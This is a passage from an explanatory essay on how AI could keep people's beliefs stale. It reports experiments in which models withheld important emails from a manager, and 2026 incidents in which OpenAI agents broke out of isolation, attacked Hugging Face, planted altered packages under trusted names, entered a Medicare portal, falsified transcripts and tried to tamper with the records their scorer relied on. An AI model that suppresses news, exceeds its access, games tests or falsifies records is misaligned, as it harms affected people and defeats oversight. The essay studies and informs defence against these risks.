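In the setting closest to Ines's case, a model sorts 20 emails for a product manager. Its hidden instructions suggest that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, will count against its performance. Zaman and colleagues compared how often the model withheld important messages on that topic and on other topics. When the instructions permitted it to treat the topic differently, Llama 3.3 70B withheld important messages on that topic 72 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 25 points more often. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no difference in nearly every condition. Llama still showed a difference of about 20 points when the instructions forbade different treatment.

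If the model hid customers' complaints from a manager, the manager could go on believing that customers are happy long after that stopped being true. The inbox test measures this suppression of news, which is one part of a cover-up, but not whether a model would change the thing the news is about. A model that wiped the manager's files would look harmless on the test as long as it forwarded the right emails.

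Good behaviour on these tests is also weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings, and the average correlation between rankings was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales. With six models, any single correlation could easily be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect a model that sells honestly to also leave people's backups alone.

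### Access to the things people rely on

The strongest evidence is for access. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It ran them as agents that could use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, and it intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

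According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached a released product. Most of this was reading and copying, which doesn't make beliefs outdated, except perhaps beliefs about who has seen the data. But an intruder who can run code on a server and modify a repository can often alter what other people rely on.

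An episode inside OpenAI's systems came closer to a covert change. Its agents got their software from an internal server, where programs requested packages by name. One group of agents stored altered software under a trusted name, so a program requesting the trusted version could have received the altered one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything had run the altered software.

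This resembles the reliance case, because the substitution would have worked only if the test system kept using the old name. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they needed a program to fetch the wrong package, not a person to believe something false. If an engineer had trusted the name, their stale belief would have been only a by-product.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI's security team wrote that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. The agent could therefore write to the server as well as read from it. The email reported no evidence that the agent had deleted data or looked at patients' records. The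 deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

None of this shows that an AI intended to make anyone's beliefs stale. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how a program would score their work. These incidents also don't show how often such an attempt succeeds, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

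An AI adversary might not have to break in, because people already give AI assistants access to their mail, files and calendars. If Ines asked one to look after her backups, it could use the permissions she had given it to wipe the drive.

### Knowing which beliefs her plans depend on

The AI would need more than access. It would have to work out which assumptions Ines's plans depend on, which assumption-based planning calls "load-bearing", to know what to change. An assistant that can read her mail might infer that she has one backup drive, that she last tested it on 1 March, and that she never opens the nightly messages. Current systems seem well able to make such inferences, but there is little direct evidence that they would use them to choose what to alter.

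The July agents are the closest example. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for ways to deceive the scoring program. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the program would read the transcripts of their work to check how they had found their answers. METR reports that they therefore did extensive research into altering or deleting those transcripts, the record they expected the program to rely on.

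The agents were wrong, however. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that hundreds of them spent days trying to get round, and they could have cheated successfully with answers they already had. Their judge was also a program with a published description, while Ines's plans are mostly in her head.

The persuasion experiments don't fill this gap. If AI persuades people by supplying more information, its success is weak evidence of how well it understands what a particular person believes and will do next.

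Such mistakes could hurt an adversary. If an AI ruins the drive in the cupboard without knowing that Ines has another at her sister's house, it gains nothing and leaves evidence that may make her wary.

### Keeping the change unnoticed

The 2026 incidents also show how long it can take people to discover what an AI has done. The table measures this time from the day each event began.

| Event | Began | Discovery | Delay |
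|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took control of OpenAI's internal software server | 26 June | OpenAI found out on 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July | At most 5 days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| An agent entered the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August | At most 54 days |
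| The same entry | 19 June | The Australian agency read OpenAI's email on 11 September | 84 days |

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. OpenAI found it in a later review of billions of agent runs and told the government about a month after that. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach, the same length of time that Ines went on trusting a dead drive. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours until a daily inbox check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

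In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the software server since May, and an OpenAI team had seen some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Like Ines with her missing messages, OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but the people responsible for security hadn't put it together.

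These delays may be shorter than those a covert adversary could achieve. The agents made little effort to stay hidden from the owners of the computers they entered, and on 4 July they used the software server so heavily that it stopped working. The list also includes only incidents that somebody discovered, which tend to be the ones that are easier to find.

There is some evidence that AI agents actively conceal what they do. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many comparable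 runs passed without incident, so that total isn't a measure of how common such behaviour is.

AI agents have falsified records and gone undetected for weeks. But nobody has shown an agent maintaining a particular person's false belief for months while everything she hears supports it, as the cover-up case requires.

### The same name, a different model

The most common covert changes involving AI are probably much duller. A developer or customer chooses a model by testing it, then uses it through an online service under a fixed name. The company running the service can change the model behind that name, for example by substituting a compressed version that costs less to run. This may also affect regulators if they assess a system once and assume the service will keep supplying it.

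Suppose Ines tests an AI model on some old backup reports on 1 March, and it finds every failure. In April the provider replaces the model with a cheaper one and keeps the name. Her belief that it finds failures may now be stale. This is a by-product case if the provider only wants to cut its costs, and a reliance case if the saving depends on customers staying because they don't notice the change.

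Customers can't inspect the model, but they can compare its answers over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to several possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so the test averages the readings from two periods and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

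The first trial of this test used 290 deliberately altered versions of five models. The test had an AUC of 0.915, meaning a 91.5% probability of giving a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC isn't the share of changes the test catches, which depends on how many false alarms the auditor accepts. Two older methods scored 0.878 and 0.670. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year with the new test and $332 or $146 with the older ones.

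The auditors then monitored 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said that it made changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. However, the auditors set a strict threshold, counting a change only when the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

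The rate is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model tested on 1 March would have about a one in five chance of having changed by 1 June. Rates varied widely between providers. One provider's endpoints changed at a rate of 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that needs only the model's answers. When its randomness is set as low as possible, a model usually gives the same first word every time it gets the same prompt. But for some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

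The auditor looks for tied prompts, records the answers, and later asks again. With three tries, a tie will look broken by chance one time in four, but five ties will all look broken by chance only about one time in a thousand. On altered versions of nine models, the test reached an AUC of 0.9, while the best other method that used only answers scored 0.61 at a similar cost.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public announcement confirmed one of these changes, in which a provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model about twice its size. The rate of changes was higher than in the 2025 audit, but the two studies used different endpoints and different rules for what to count.

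Neither test shows why the answers changed or whether they got worse. New hardware can produce the same test result as a new model, and the provider may not know anything is wrong. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made its Claude models give worse answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

A dishonest provider could also try to recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that a good audit must be accurate, efficient and able to withstand this tactic. Unusual prompts, such as a single letter, are easier to recognise than ordinary questions. Customers who buy access through a reseller must also trust the reseller, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for these customers.

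### Traces, and AI on the defender's side

Acting on the world leaves traces that talk does not. If an AI persuades Ines to cancel her backups, she may defend the decision as her own, and nothing in her office will show otherwise. But if it ruins her drive, the damage remains, and anyone who tests the drive will find it. During its cleanup in July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It also found login credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same attack.

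This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could secretly alter a great many things at once. Suppose each change independently has a 2 percent chance of being noticed, and discovering one exposes them all. The AI then has a 98 percent chance of keeping one change secret, a 36 percent chance with 50 changes, and less than a 2 percent chance with 200. Traces protect a population better than they protect Ines, because her adversary has to change only one drive. They help her only if somebody checks for them before she needs the drive, and in Australia nobody checked for weeks.

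Defenders can use AI too. A program can run a test restore every night, and checking an endpoint every hour with the 2026 test costs about 52 cents a year on average. OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continually try to break their security, because production systems change quickly and past guarantees may no longer hold. This is advice against relying on the persistence assumption. The company also claims that its public products' safeguards would have flagged the July attack as unsafe.

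AI monitoring has weaknesses of its own. METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts from July, so it had to use AI agents to read most of them, and it described those agents as often unreliable. A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy, and some of the July agents had altered theirs. In June the monitoring tool raised an alert the day after agents took control of the software server, but staff decided to let the test continue, so better detection alone would not have helped.

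We don't yet know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A defender knows what she owns and can test it whenever she likes, but an attacker needs only one thing she has forgotten to test. If Ines uses an AI model from an online service as her monitor, the provider may change the model. She could test it like any other monitor, by unplugging the drive now and then.
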